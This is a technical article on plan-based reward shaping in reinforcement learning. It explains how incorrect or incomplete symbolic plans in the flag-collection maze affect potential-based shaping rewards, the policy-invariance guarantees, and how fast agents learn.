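# Plan-Based Reward Shaping with Incorrect or Incomplete Plans

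## How a plan becomes extra reward, and the ways the plan can be wrong

Plan-based reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Someone who knows the outline of a task writes it down as a small symbolic model, planning software computes a plan from that model, and the agent receives extra reward for getting further along the plan. Grzes and Kudenko of the University of York introduced the technique in 2008 in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*. The agent still has to learn the details, such as which way to turn to get from one room to the next, but it no longer has to discover the whole sequence of steps by chance.

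The model is the weak point because people write it from rules of thumb and partial knowledge, and a faulty model usually yields a faulty plan. Researchers who study wrong plans examine how much a fault slows the agent down, whether the agent can find and repair it, and whether the agent still learns the best behaviour for the real task. Related methods are in use today. In *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control*, Jewett and Saisubramanian (2025) shape reward with the values of states in an expert's abstract model. They assume that experts can often supply an accurate model.

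### Learning from reward

Researchers describe the agent's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent knows neither T nor R at the start.

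A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An optimal policy yields the most discounted reward in the long run. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the usual setting in this line of work, 100 points received 100 moves from now are worth about 37 points today.

The agent stores its experience as Q-values. Q(s, a) is its current estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if it takes action a in state s and carries on from there. A common learning method, SARSA, corrects one estimate after every move:

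Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action the agent takes next. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate shifts towards the new evidence. Q-learning replaces Q(s′, a′) in this formula with the highest Q-value available in s′, so it estimates the value of the best behaviour even while the agent is still trying worse ones. The agent has to explore, because if it always takes the action with the highest Q-value, it may never discover a better one. Under ε-greedy exploration, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise the action with the highest Q-value.

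This learning is slow when the only reward comes at the end. Suppose an agent with every Q-value at zero and α = 0.1 wanders through a maze and receives 100 points on leaving it. The update raises the Q-value of its last move from 0 to 10 and changes nothing else, because every earlier move led to a state whose Q-values were still zero. If the agent repeats the route, the second-to-last move rises to 0.99 in the next episode, and the third-to-last to about 0.1 in the one after. The signal travels back one move per episode, shrinking as it goes, and until it reaches a state the agent has no basis for choosing a move there. Many experiments therefore add eligibility traces, which spread each update over the moves just made, with fading weight, but these help only to a limited extent. *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) uses a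 setting at which the weight falls to about one per cent within five moves.

### The flag-collection domain

The York experiments share a test task designed to make this difficulty worse. Walls divide a grid of 13 by 18 cells into five rooms (A to E) and two halls (A and B). Rooms A to D each contain one of the six flags, and room E contains the other two, flags E and F. The agent starts in hall A and picks up a flag by stepping onto its cell. The episode ends when the agent reaches the exit, however many flags it has collected, and it receives no reward before then. In later versions, the reward is 100 points per flag, up to 600. The 2008 agent could move in eight directions, and its successors could move in four.

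A state consists of the agent's position and the set of flags it holds, which gives 14,976 combinations. This is a small state space by present standards, but the layout makes the task hard. Room D is next to the start, so an agent can take flag D, walk out and collect its 100 points almost at once. The full tour earns six times as much, and at γ = 0.99 it is still the better choice if it takes fewer than about 178 extra moves. But the agent gets the short route's reward early and often, so that route's Q-values grow first and the agent increasingly favors it.

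Grzes and Kudenko ran SARSA on the maze ten times without shaping, and it never learned to bring more than one flag. It settled on collecting flag D and going to the exit. DynaQ, which also learns how the maze responds to its moves and uses that knowledge for extra, simulated updates, averaged 5.4 flags without shaping. How much sparse reward hurts performance therefore depends a good deal on the learning algorithm, and so does how much a bad plan hurts it.

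### From a plan to a potential

The symbolic model uses STRIPS, a planning language that began as a program for robots. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described it in *STRIPS* at the Stanford Research Institute, intending it for a robot that navigates and pushes boxes. A STRIPS model lists the facts that hold at the start, the facts that should hold at the end, and the available actions, called operators. Each operator has preconditions, a list of facts it deletes and a list of facts it adds. Any fact that an operator does not add or delete stays the same, so the modeller does not have to write that boxes stay put when the robot moves past them.

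The flag maze needs only two operators:

- MOVE(from, to) requires that the robot is in the first area and that the two areas are next to each other. It deletes the fact that the robot is in the first area and adds the fact that it is in the second.
- TAKE(flag, area) requires that the flag and the robot are both in the area. It deletes the flag's location and adds the fact that the robot has taken the flag.

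The modeller also adds the location of each flag, the doors between areas, and the goal of having the robot in room D with all six flags taken. The planner works under a closed-world assumption, meaning it treats any fact missing from the list as false. If the modeller forgets a door, the planner therefore plans as if that door did not exist.

The planner returns a list of actions. For the full maze, Efthymiadis (2014), in *Knowledge-Based Reward Shaping with Knowledge Revision in Reinforcement Learning*, prints one with 17 entries, which collects the flags in the order C, E, F, B, A, D. (The 2008 list has 16, because it goes from hall B straight into room A.) A shorter case shows the mechanism better. Efthymiadis and colleagues consider a maze with a single flag, flag A in room A, for which the plan is:

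MOVE(hallA, roomA), TAKE(flagA, roomA), MOVE(roomA, hallA), MOVE(hallA, roomD)

A list of actions is hard for a learning agent to use, because the agent observes its current state but not which symbolic action it is carrying out. The software therefore converts the list into a numbered sequence of abstract states, each consisting of the facts that hold after an action. The abstract state "in room A, holding flag A" covers every cell of room A, so the agent still has to learn how to cross those cells. The six-flag maze has 448 abstract states (seven areas times 64 sets of flags), and a plan specifies one path through them.

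The number of the step then gives the potential:

Φ(s) = step × ω, with ω = maximum reward / number of steps in the plan

Grzes and Kudenko used the bare step number. The later scaling factor ω gives long and short plans the same top potential, so that a comparison between two plans does not turn on their length. For a move from s to s′ the agent receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of whatever the task itself pays, and the sum takes the place of r in the SARSA or Q-learning update. For the single-flag plan, with 100 points to win and four steps to make, ω is 25:

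| Step | Abstract state | Potential | Shaping reward on arrival from the step before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | in hall A | 0 | none |
| 1 | in room A | 25 | 24.75 |
| 2 | in room A, holding flag A | 50 | 24.50 |
| 3 | in hall A, holding flag A | 75 | 24.25 |
| 4 | in room D, holding flag A | 100 | 24.00 |

The agent now gets a signal the first time it walks through the right door, before it reaches the exit. Moves that don't change the potential bring a small penalty, which at potential 75 is 0.99 × 75 − 75 = −0.75. The exit has potential zero, so the last move gives a shaping reward of −100, which offsets the task's reward of 100. This is deliberate, because it makes the discounted shaping rewards cancel out over a whole episode. That cancellation is the basis of policy invariance, the property that shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

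Grzes and Kudenko also tested a potential that uses no plan and rises by one for each flag the agent holds. It favours whichever flag is nearest, regardless of how that affects the rest of the tour. With SARSA and a correct plan, only agents whose potential included the plan learned to bring all six flags, and they did not do so in every run.

### States that the plan leaves out

A plan passes through only a few of the 448 abstract states, so the designer has to choose a potential for the rest. This choice matters a great deal when the plan is wrong, but hardly at all when the plan is right and the agent follows it.

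Suppose the model contains a door between rooms E and B that does not exist. At step 6 of the plan, the agent is in room E with flags C, E and F, and at step 7 it is in room B with the same three flags. The real route goes back through room C and hall B, but the plan has no step where the agent is in either place with those three flags.

The simplest choice is to give every off-plan state a potential of zero. With bare step numbers as potentials, the agent loses 6 points when it moves out of room E, but only 0.06 when it wastes a move inside the room. Entering room B would bring 6.93 points, which more than makes up for the loss. But at this stage the agent has never reached room B with those flags, and it experiences a large penalty for leaving room E. Grzes and Kudenko rejected the zero rule because this penalty may stop the agent from ever leaving the state that precedes the impossible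 step.

Their alternative gives an off-plan state the potential of the last plan state visited. The agent then keeps its potential of 6 through room C and hall B, with a penalty of 0.06 per move, and gains 0.93 on entering room B. Leaving the plan brings no reward and almost no penalty. The agent can enter the same off-plan state after different plan steps, so that state's potential would keep changing. The 2008 algorithm therefore stores the highest value with which the agent has entered each off-plan state and uses that. Efthymiadis and colleagues describe the rule without this refinement. *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023) defines the potential by the highest plan step achieved so far. All these potentials are dynamic because they depend on where the agent has already been, so policy invariance holds only under extra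 conditions.

### The kinds of error

Efthymiadis divides faulty knowledge into two classes. Knowledge is incorrect when the model includes something the environment lacks, so the plan may contain steps the agent cannot achieve. It is incomplete when the model omits something the environment contains, so the plan may lack steps the agent should take. The distinction is useful, but one mistake can easily cause both problems. For example, if a modeller wrongly places flag A in room B, the model includes a flag that isn't in that room and omits the flag from the room where it actually is.

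The plainest case of a step that cannot be achieved is a phantom flag. Efthymiadis and colleagues take the single-flag maze from above and add a flag C to the model, in room C, where in reality there is none. The plan grows from five abstract states to ten. It now leads first to hall B, then to room C, then to "in room C, holding flag C", and only afterwards to room A and the real flag. The damage goes well beyond the one bad step. Steps 3 to 9 all include flag C among the things the agent holds, so not one of them can ever occur, and that goes for the steps that would have rewarded fetching flag A as well. What remains of the plan is a reward for walking to room C. And since hall B and hall A without any flags are steps 1 and 0 of the same plan, the agent pays about 11 points for each of them on its way back, if the total is still 100 points over nine steps. (It would keep its points under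 the highest-step-so-far definition.)

An impossible connection, such as the imaginary door between rooms E and B, leaves more of the plan usable than the previous kind of mistake. The agent can still reach room B with flags C, E and F by taking a detour, and every remaining step from there is good. A false door is harmless if no plan uses it, but a planner that searches for short plans will tend to use one when it seems to save steps.

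The opposite error is to leave a real door out of the model, so that the planner doesn't know about a shortcut. Grzes and Kudenko did this with a door between rooms E and B. The plan then takes the long way through room C and hall B, and every step of it can be achieved. If the agent finds the door, it jumps from step 6 to step 9 in one move and receives the difference in potential, so the shaping reward favours the shortcut even though the plan does not contain it. If the model instead lacked the door between hall B and room C, and there were no other way in, the planner could find no plan that included flags C, E and F. A modeller would notice that before learning began.

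Missing goals give no such warning. In another of the 2008 tests, the planner had no information about flag B and still produced a good plan for the other five. The potential then gives the agent no incentive to collect flag B. Worse, once the agent picks it up, its set of flags no longer matches any state in the plan, so it stops earning shaping reward for further progress. A missing action has a similar effect. If one of the doors were locked, a model with only MOVE and TAKE would have no operator for unlocking it, and the agent would have to learn to unlock it on its own.

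A plan with its steps in the wrong order fits neither of Efthymiadis's classes, because it can arise from a model in which every fact is true and none is missing. Most STRIPS planners count every action as one step, whether it is crossing a large hall or taking a flag. To imitate the result, Grzes and Kudenko merged the two halls into one and had the plan collect the flags in the order B, A, C, E, F, D, which gets all six but requires a longer walk than necessary. A worse case is an order that the agent cannot carry out at all. In a crafting game used by Müller and colleagues, the plan begins with collecting four pieces of wood, but the agent can carry only one at a time.

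Müller and colleagues also describe ambiguous steps. Their example is a household robot that needs a particular key for each door. The human expert cannot tell the keys apart and writes "pick up any key". The robot can complete this step with the right key or a wrong one, and it receives the same shaping reward either way. The equivalent in the flag maze would be the step "holding a flag from room E" in a version of the task where only flag F gives a reward. The potential guides the agent to the right room, but the agent must learn from the task's own reward which flag to take.

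All of these errors are in the model or the plan, but the method also relies on a mapping from detailed states to abstract ones, which can be wrong even when the model is right. Suppose the coordinates that define room A extend one column too far, into hall A. An agent standing in the hall then collects the 24.75 points for entering the room without having gone through the door. Correcting the list of doors and flags would not help. In the maze, researchers can rule out this error because a table of coordinates gives the room for each cell, and Efthymiadis assumes an exact mapping of that kind. A robot that has to judge from a camera image whether it is holding a key has no such table. Müller and colleagues explicitly allow for imperfect detection of the symbolic facts, although they list it under the same heading as ambiguous steps. The two problems can look identical to the agent, since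 both give it credit in the wrong state, but an ambiguous step has to be made more precise, while imperfect detection requires a better detector.

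## What the proofs guarantee when the plan is wrong

Any error in the plan or the mapping gives some states a potential that is too high or too low. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that such errors cannot change which policies are optimal. Their proof of policy invariance holds for any fixed potential function, even one computed from a nonsensical plan. But the proof has conditions, and plan-based shaping does not automatically meet them when off-plan states keep the potential of the last plan state.

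### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounted back to the start, its shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so those terms cancel. The same happens to every later pair. After N moves only the two ends of the sum remain:

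γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the task goes on for ever and the potentials are bounded, γᴺ shrinks towards zero and the first of these terms disappears. Write U for the discounted reward that the task itself pays along the route, and U_Φ for the total with shaping. Then

U_Φ = U − Φ(s₀)

Shaping lowers the return of every policy that starts in s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies doesn't change. This also holds when moves have random outcomes, where each policy's expected return drops by Φ(s₀). Similarly, the optimal Q-value of action a in state s falls from Q*(s, a) to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The ranking of actions in s doesn't change because Φ(s) is the same for all of them.

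The argument requires only that Φ assign a bounded number to each state, so Φ does not have to be correct. A phantom flag puts high potentials on states that cannot occur, and these have no effect because no route passes through those states. If a room's coordinates extend one column too far, a few cells get the wrong potential, but it cancels like any other. The order of the two terms in the shaping formula does matter. Grzes and Kudenko print the formula with s and s′ swapped, presumably by mistake, and in that form the terms would not cancel.

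*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates the theorem and its converse, that no other form of shaping reward for a move is safe without further assumptions about the environment. In the standard cautionary example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it rode in circles to collect the reward repeatedly. With potential-based shaping, the shaping reward for a loop that returns to state s after k moves is γᵏΦ(s) − Φ(s), which is never above zero if the potentials are positive.

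### A plan that leads into a dead end

A bad plan can mislead an agent without changing the optimal policy. Suppose, for example, that a corridor leads from the start to an exit, where the agent receives 100 points, and also to a dead end called A. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The plan wrongly directs the agent to A, so Φ(A) = 50, and every other state has potential 0.

Entering A gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 50 − 0 = 45. Leaving A gives 0.9 × 0 − 50 = −50, which is discounted to −45 because it comes one move later, so the detour's shaping rewards sum to zero. Waiting in A doesn't change that total. Each idle move gives 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5, and with one idle move the sum is 45 − 0.9 × 5 − 0.81 × 50 = 0.

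Without shaping, leaving A at once is worth 90, since the exit is then one move away, and idling for one move first is worth 81. Shaping lowers both values by exactly 50, to 40 and 31, so an agent that knew all the values would still walk out.

An agent that has just started learning doesn't have these values. Suppose it uses Q-learning with α = 0.1 and all its Q-values start at zero. Entering A raises the Q-value of that move to 4.5. Leaving once then lowers the Q-value of leaving to about −4.6, while staying once lowers the Q-value of staying to only −0.5. A greedy agent that has tried each once will stay, although the optimal policy is to leave.

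The last-plan-state rule softens this. The corridor is not part of the plan, so it has potential 0 on the way in and keeps A's 50 on the way out:

| Move | Shaping reward if off-plan states have potential 0 | Shaping reward if they keep the last plan state's potential |
|---|---|---|
| From the corridor into A | 45 | 45 |
| Staying in A | −5 | −5 |
| From A back to the corridor | −50 | −5 |
| From the corridor to the exit, after visiting A | 0 | −50 |

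The agent now loses no more points by leaving A than by staying. It still loses the 50 points, but at the exit, where the task's 100 points more than offset them. This works only because the plan omits the corridor. If the door of A led straight back to the start, and the start were step 0 of the plan, the agent would lose 50 points on leaving under either rule.

Wiewiora found that an agent shaped with a fixed potential behaves exactly like an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at Φ(s) instead of zero, as long as both choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as greedy and ε-greedy agents do. Bahrpeyma also covers this result. A wrong plan therefore has the same effect as wrong initial Q-values, which the agent has to correct through experience. In the example, the agent starts as if every action in A were worth 50.

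### Where an episode stops

In an episodic task, the sum of shaping rewards ends at a last state s_N and still contains the term γᴺΦ(s_N). The last state depends on the agent's actions, so this term can change which policy is best. Marek Grześ, who with Kudenko had introduced plan-based shaping, examined the term in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

His counterexample has two terminal states, both one move from a state with potential 0. The first has reward 0 and potential 1,000, and the second has reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the agent gets 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 900 and 109.

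Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops fixes this. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward of the final move to zero instead, but that fails because the leftover then comes from the state just before the end, where potentials may differ just as much. The flag maze needs the rule even though it has only one exit cell. A state includes the flags the agent holds, so the exit cell corresponds to 64 terminal states, and a plan gives them different potentials. Efthymiadis and colleagues set all these potentials to zero.

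Time limits are easier to overlook. If the software ends an episode after a fixed number of moves, Grześ requires the potential of the last state reached to be zero too, but only for that episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) repeats the requirement for deep learning, where such limits are routine. Without it, an agent in the dead-end example that sits in A until a ten-move limit would finish with 0.9¹⁰ × 50, or about 17 points, which come from the shaping and not from the task. The agent would then do better by sitting still than by taking any route whose task reward is worth less than that.

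### A potential that changes

The 1999 proof assumes that each state has one potential for good. The last-plan-state rule breaks this assumption, since the corridor has potential 0 at one moment and 50 at another. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the proof by adding the time of each visit to the formula:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time it arrives in s′. The agent must use the same potential for a state when it leaves as when it entered. The terms then cancel in pairs as before, and the total is again U − Φ(s₀, t₀).

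The cancellation can fail if the potential of A changes between the agent's arrival and its departure. Suppose the agent enters A while Φ(A) = 50 and collects its 45 points, and someone then corrects the potential to 0 before it leaves. If the software uses the new value, the agent loses nothing by leaving and keeps 45 points for a pointless visit. If the software uses the value from the time of entry, the agent loses 50 points when it leaves.

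Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with deliberately useless potentials. A Q-learning agent had to find the 41-step route through a maze, and every time it entered a state, the program drew a new potential at random between 0 and 50. In a second version, the draw ranged from 0 to the distance from the goal, so that on average the potential pushed the agent away from the goal. Although neither potential function ever converged, both kinds of agent learned the route in 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, but more slowly than agents without shaping. The experiment refuted some researchers' claim that an agent could not converge before its potential did.

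### A learner that would get there anyway

Policy invariance means that shaping leaves the task's optimal policies unchanged, but whether an agent finds one depends on its learning algorithm. For tabular Q-learning, Devlin and Kudenko list the standard conditions for convergence: the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the rewards are bounded, and exploration and the learning rate fall to zero.

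The dead-end example shows why exploration has to continue. Suppose the corridor always has potential 0 and the agent is purely greedy from the start. Once the agent has happened to enter A, the Q-value for entering A is positive. That value falls as the agent learns that leaving A is penalised, but it never reaches zero. Every other action in the corridor still has a Q-value of exactly zero, so the agent enters and leaves A forever and never tries the exit, even though the shaping has not changed the task's optimal policy. This is a deduction from the update rule, not a published experiment. A small probability of random moves is enough to break the loop.

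Experiments also have to end, and the theorem guarantees a shaped agent nothing better than what its algorithm would eventually reach without shaping. Grzes and Kudenko's unshaped SARSA agents were still bringing only one flag after 100,000 episodes. Efthymiadis and colleagues acknowledge that agents with faulty plans sometimes fail to find the optimal policy within a practical time limit. Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. In a test by Müller and Kudenko, agents with the true optimal values as their potential failed to converge in 100,000 steps when their Q-values started at 1 or −1.

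### Whole returns and one-step updates

The theorem for changing potentials compares the total reward of whole routes, whereas most agents use methods such as SARSA and Q-learning, which update one move at a time. If the state doesn't record how far the agent has got in the plan, the same move from the same state can bring different shaping rewards, with nothing in the state to explain the difference.

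The dead-end example can be worked through to see whether this matters. What follows is an inference from the update rule, and neither Grzes and Kudenko nor Devlin and Kudenko report such a case. Use the last-plan-state rule without any refinement, and suppose the agent has learned to go straight from the corridor to the exit. Its Q-value for that move is 100. Now it explores the detour:

- Entering A pays 45.
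- Leaving A costs 5 and puts the agent back in the corridor, which by its own records is worth 100. Leaving therefore appears to be worth −5 + 0.9 × 100 = 85.
- Entering A appears to be worth 45 + 0.9 × 85 = 121.5.

That is more than 100, so the agent starts to prefer the detour. The true shaped total of the detour is only 81, because an agent that has been in A loses 50 points at the exit. The corridor's value of 100 was learned on visits when the agent had no potential to lose. As the agent takes the detour more often, more of its visits to the corridor carry the potential of 50, and the estimate for the exit falls. Once the average potential in the corridor rises above about 26.5, the direct route looks better again. The agent returns to it, the average drops, and the agent starts to prefer the detour again. Neither choice is stable, even though the theorem ranks the two routes correctly.

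More generally, a move's estimate is too high when the agent enters the next state with a higher potential than it usually has there, and too low when the potential is lower than usual. This explains why the random potentials of 2012 did no lasting harm. The program drew each potential without regard to how the agent had arrived, so a state's average potential was the same for every route into it, and over many visits the agent learned as if that average were a fixed potential. The maze test shows that a potential need not settle, but it does not include potentials that depend on the agent's past, as those in plan-based shaping do.

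Grzes and Kudenko's 2008 algorithm stores the highest potential for each off-plan state in an array called Max. An agent that arrives with a lower potential takes the stored value and carries it onwards. The stored values are meant to stop the potential of off-plan states from changing continually, which Grzes and Kudenko say might be bad for the convergence of the value function.

In the example, the first return from A sets the corridor's potential to 50 for every later visit, including on the way in. The agent now gains its 45 points on entering the corridor and loses 5 on going into A. From the corridor, the exit is worth 100 − 50 = 50 and the detour is worth 31, so the correct order is restored, with the same difference of 19 as in the unshaped task. As a useful side effect, the shaping no longer rewards a wrong plan step.

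One can also infer, beyond the stated purpose, that the original theorem of 1999 eventually applies if the program keeps the array Max from one episode to the next. An entry in Max can only rise and can never exceed the top step of the plan, so with 448 abstract states and 16 steps, the array can change only a finite number of times. After the last change, each state has one fixed potential, as the theorem requires. Whatever the agent learned before then acts as a starting guess, which it can correct if it is still exploring and its learning rate is not yet close to zero.

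Efthymiadis and colleagues leave out the array and rely on the theorem for changing potentials, which covers the totals but does not repair the one-step estimates. An alternative to the array is to add the last plan step to the agent's state, so that "in the corridor, having reached A" has its own Q-values. Bahrpeyma treats a potential that depends on the current plan step in this way, as a fixed function of an enlarged state. For the maze, this could multiply the 14,976 states by up to 18, the number of steps in the longer plan counting step 0, which is a substantial increase for a table. A potential based on the highest step achieved so far likewise requires adding that step to the state. Setting the potential to zero at a time limit requires adding the time, because an agent without a clock cannot tell when the limit is near.

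### Several agents learning together

When several agents learn in one environment, each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, so a Nash equilibrium replaces the optimal policy as the solution. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. With the other agents' policies held fixed, shaping only subtracts the potential of the first state from an agent's return, so the agent's best responses stay the same.

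A game can have several equilibria, and shaping influences which one the agents learn. In a small two-agent test game, the first agent chooses between a safe route with a reward of 9 and a stage where both agents must pick the same action. The reward there is 10 for a match and −10 for a mismatch. Over 100 runs, unshaped agents learned to match 72% of the time, while agents with a potential that favoured matching did so every time. When the potential favoured mismatching, the agents never learned to match and settled on the safe route. No agents with a potential learned to mismatch, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium. Agents did learn to mismatch when they received a plain bonus for it that was not potential-based.

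So bad advice can do permanent damage in this game, whereas it would only slow the learning of a single agent that meets the conditions for convergence. The loss here is one point out of ten, but the theorem does not limit it to that. Bad advice can also help by accident. In the 2012 version, the safe route gave a reward of 5, and unshaped agents learned to match in fewer than one run in ten. Random potentials raised that fraction.

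The condition on final states also applies to games, but the 2011 proof omits it. Grześ ends the same game after two moves and leaves a large positive potential on the mismatch state. The agents then keep the shaping reward for reaching that state, so deliberate mismatching becomes an equilibrium that the original game does not have.

### When the plan itself changes

Some agents correct their domain model during learning and then compute a new plan. Bahrpeyma separates this from the changes discussed so far. Under the last-plan-state rule, the potential varies because the agent moves through the plan, but the rule for computing it stays the same. A correction changes that rule.

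Devlin and Kudenko's theorem still applies to whole returns, but Bahrpeyma argues that its scope depends on what causes the potential to change. If the potential changes on a schedule set in advance, including time in the state is enough for invariance to hold. If the potential depends on a record the agent keeps, such as how often it has visited each state, the state must include that record too. If the potential depends on the agent's own Q-values or current policy, invariance holds at most for a very large process that combines the environment and the learner, and Bahrpeyma warns against claiming it for the original task.

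If an agent deletes a flag from its model after failing to find it often enough, its shaping rewards depend on its tally of failures. An ordinary Q-table for the maze doesn't include that tally. So while the agent is still revising its model, the guarantee applies to the maze and the tally together, not to the Q-values the agent is actually learning.

The timing of a revision also matters. A revision between episodes is harmless to the totals, because the potential has just returned to zero at the exit and the next episode begins with the new plan. If the plan changes during an episode, the potential subtracted when the agent leaves its current state must be the value used when it entered. Algorithms that store old moves and learn from them again can also go wrong by mixing potentials from two plans. Suppose an agent once left A when Φ(A) was 50 and the corridor's potential was 0, for a shaping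 reward of −50, and a new plan gives A a potential of 0 and the corridor 40. Recomputing both potentials gives a reward of 36. Recomputing only the corridor's gives 36 − 50 = −14, which matches neither plan, so the cancellation fails. Bahrpeyma accepts recomputing both, but cautions that the agent is then solving a new shaped task after every revision.

If the revisions stop, the last model yields a fixed potential once the plan step is part of the state or the Max array has settled. Policy invariance holds from then on, even if that model still contains errors. The theorem does not guarantee that the revisions will stop or that the last plan will be better than the first.

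## Calculating how a wrong plan slows early learning

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, despite policy invariance. However, the agent's first updates can be calculated with simple arithmetic, and we can use them to work out which mistakes in a plan slow learning significantly.

### A wrong plan as a wrong first guess

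Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note that first appeared in 2003, proved the equivalence between a fixed potential and initial Q-values by comparing two Q-learning agents that make the same moves. The first receives shaping rewards and starts with some table of values Q(s, a). The second receives no shaping and starts with Q(s, a) + Φ(s). After a move from s to s′ with task reward r, each agent corrects its estimate by α times an error:

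- First agent: r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)
- Second agent: r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two lines contain the same terms when multiplied out. Both tables therefore change by the same amount, and the second stays Φ(s) above the first after every later move. The gap is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that compares Q-values within a state picks the same action from either table. Wiewiora extends the result to SARSA and eligibility traces.

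A wrong plan therefore delays learning by the number of updates the agent needs to unlearn it. Suppose a plan has inflated a Q-value to 45 when the correct value is 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the error, so after k updates the value is 45 × 0.9ᵏ. The value takes about 36 updates to fall to 1.

That figure assumes that every update aims at the correct value of 0. But an abstract state such as "in room C" covers every cell of the room, so a mistake about room C inflates all of those cells at once. A move from one cell to the next then has a target of 0.99 × 45 = 44.55, and the update removes only 0.045 points instead of 4.5. If all the values in the room fall together, each round of updates multiplies them by 0.999, and the fall from 45 to 1 takes about 3,800 rounds. (This is a deduction from the update rule for an agent that stays in the room. In practice,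 the agent will leave once a door looks better than another lap.)

Guesses that are too low can be worse. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. In a deterministic environment, an agent whose Q-values start too high finds the goal in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, because each move it tries loses value and it turns to moves it hasn't tried. If its Q-values start too low, it may need exponential time. Leaving a flag out of the model amounts to guessing too low. The agent knows as much about that flag as an unshaped agent would, but the rest of the plan draws it elsewhere.

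Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that shaping with a dynamic potential is not equivalent to setting initial Q-values. The proof of equivalence needs the gap between the two Q-tables to stay at Φ(s), but initial Q-values are set only once. Under the last-plan-state rule, the corridor in the dead-end example has two potentials, and no single initial value can match both. The equivalence holds again if the state includes the plan step.

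Wiewiora's algebra also shows that replacing the potential during learning adds Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s) to every estimate the matching unshaped agent has in state s, however well the agent had already learned it. Suppose a correction to the plan lowers the potential of A from 50 to 0. If the agent still overrates A by 50, the correction removes the error. But if the agent has already unlearned the error, its estimates for A are now 50 points too low. Müller and Kudenko leave to future work how to change a potential while keeping partly learned Q-values.

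### How long the reward for a plan step lasts

Each move without progress costs the agent a small penalty, and Müller and colleagues calculated how many moves it takes for these penalties to use up the reward for reaching a plan step. Let the agent go from a state s to a state s′ at the next plan step, and then make n moves without further progress. Its discounted shaping rewards sum to

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + (γ + γ² + … + γⁿ)(γ − 1)Φ(s′) = γⁿ⁺¹Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

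This total is zero when γⁿ⁺¹ = Φ(s)/Φ(s′), which gives

n = log_γ(Φ(s)/Φ(s′)) − 1

The value of n depends only on the ratio of the two potentials, so multiplying the whole potential by a constant doesn't change it. With a linear potential and γ = 0.99, n is about 68 between steps 1 and 2, where the ratio is 1/2, but only about 8 between steps 10 and 11, where the ratio is 10/11. Beyond step 99, the agent would lose points on the move that completes a step.

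Surplus steps therefore do damage even if the agent can carry them out easily. They push the useful steps to higher numbers, where the reward runs out sooner. Müller and colleagues' household task includes a plan of this kind, with ten pointless steps in the first room. The formula gives these values for γ = 0.99:

| Useful step | Moves before the total turns negative | The same with ten surplus steps earlier in the plan |
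|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 68 | 8 |
| From 2 to 3 | 39 | 7 |
| From 5 to 6 | 17 | 5 |
| From 10 to 11 | 8 | 4 |

Surplus steps at the end of a plan do not have this effect, because they leave the ratios between the earlier steps alone.

The formula also applies to the imaginary door between rooms E and B, where the agent must detour between steps 6 and 7. The reward for moving from step 5 to step 6 covers about 17 moves. If the detour is longer than that, the agent is in deficit by the time it enters room B. If the plan had ten surplus steps at the start, the agent would be in deficit after about five moves.

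A deficit does not mean that the agent prefers to go back, though. The formula compares the total with zero because untried moves still have Q-values of zero early in learning. An agent that stays at the old plan step for the same n + 1 moves collects γⁿ⁺¹Φ(s) − Φ(s), which is less than the γⁿ⁺¹Φ(s′) − Φ(s) it collects by advancing, however long the plan is. So once the agent has good estimates for both courses, it values progress above staying put. The number n measures how long the early push lasts.

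### A potential that grows exponentially

To keep the push from fading, Müller and colleagues make the potential grow by a constant factor b at each step:

Φ(s) = R_G · b^step / b^|P|

Here R_G is the reward for reaching the goal and |P| is the number of steps in the plan. The ratio between neighbouring steps is always 1/b, so n = log_γ(1/b) − 1 at every step. Completing a step brings a positive reward only if b is greater than 1/γ, which is about 1.01 at γ = 0.99. With the chosen value of b = 32, n is about 344.

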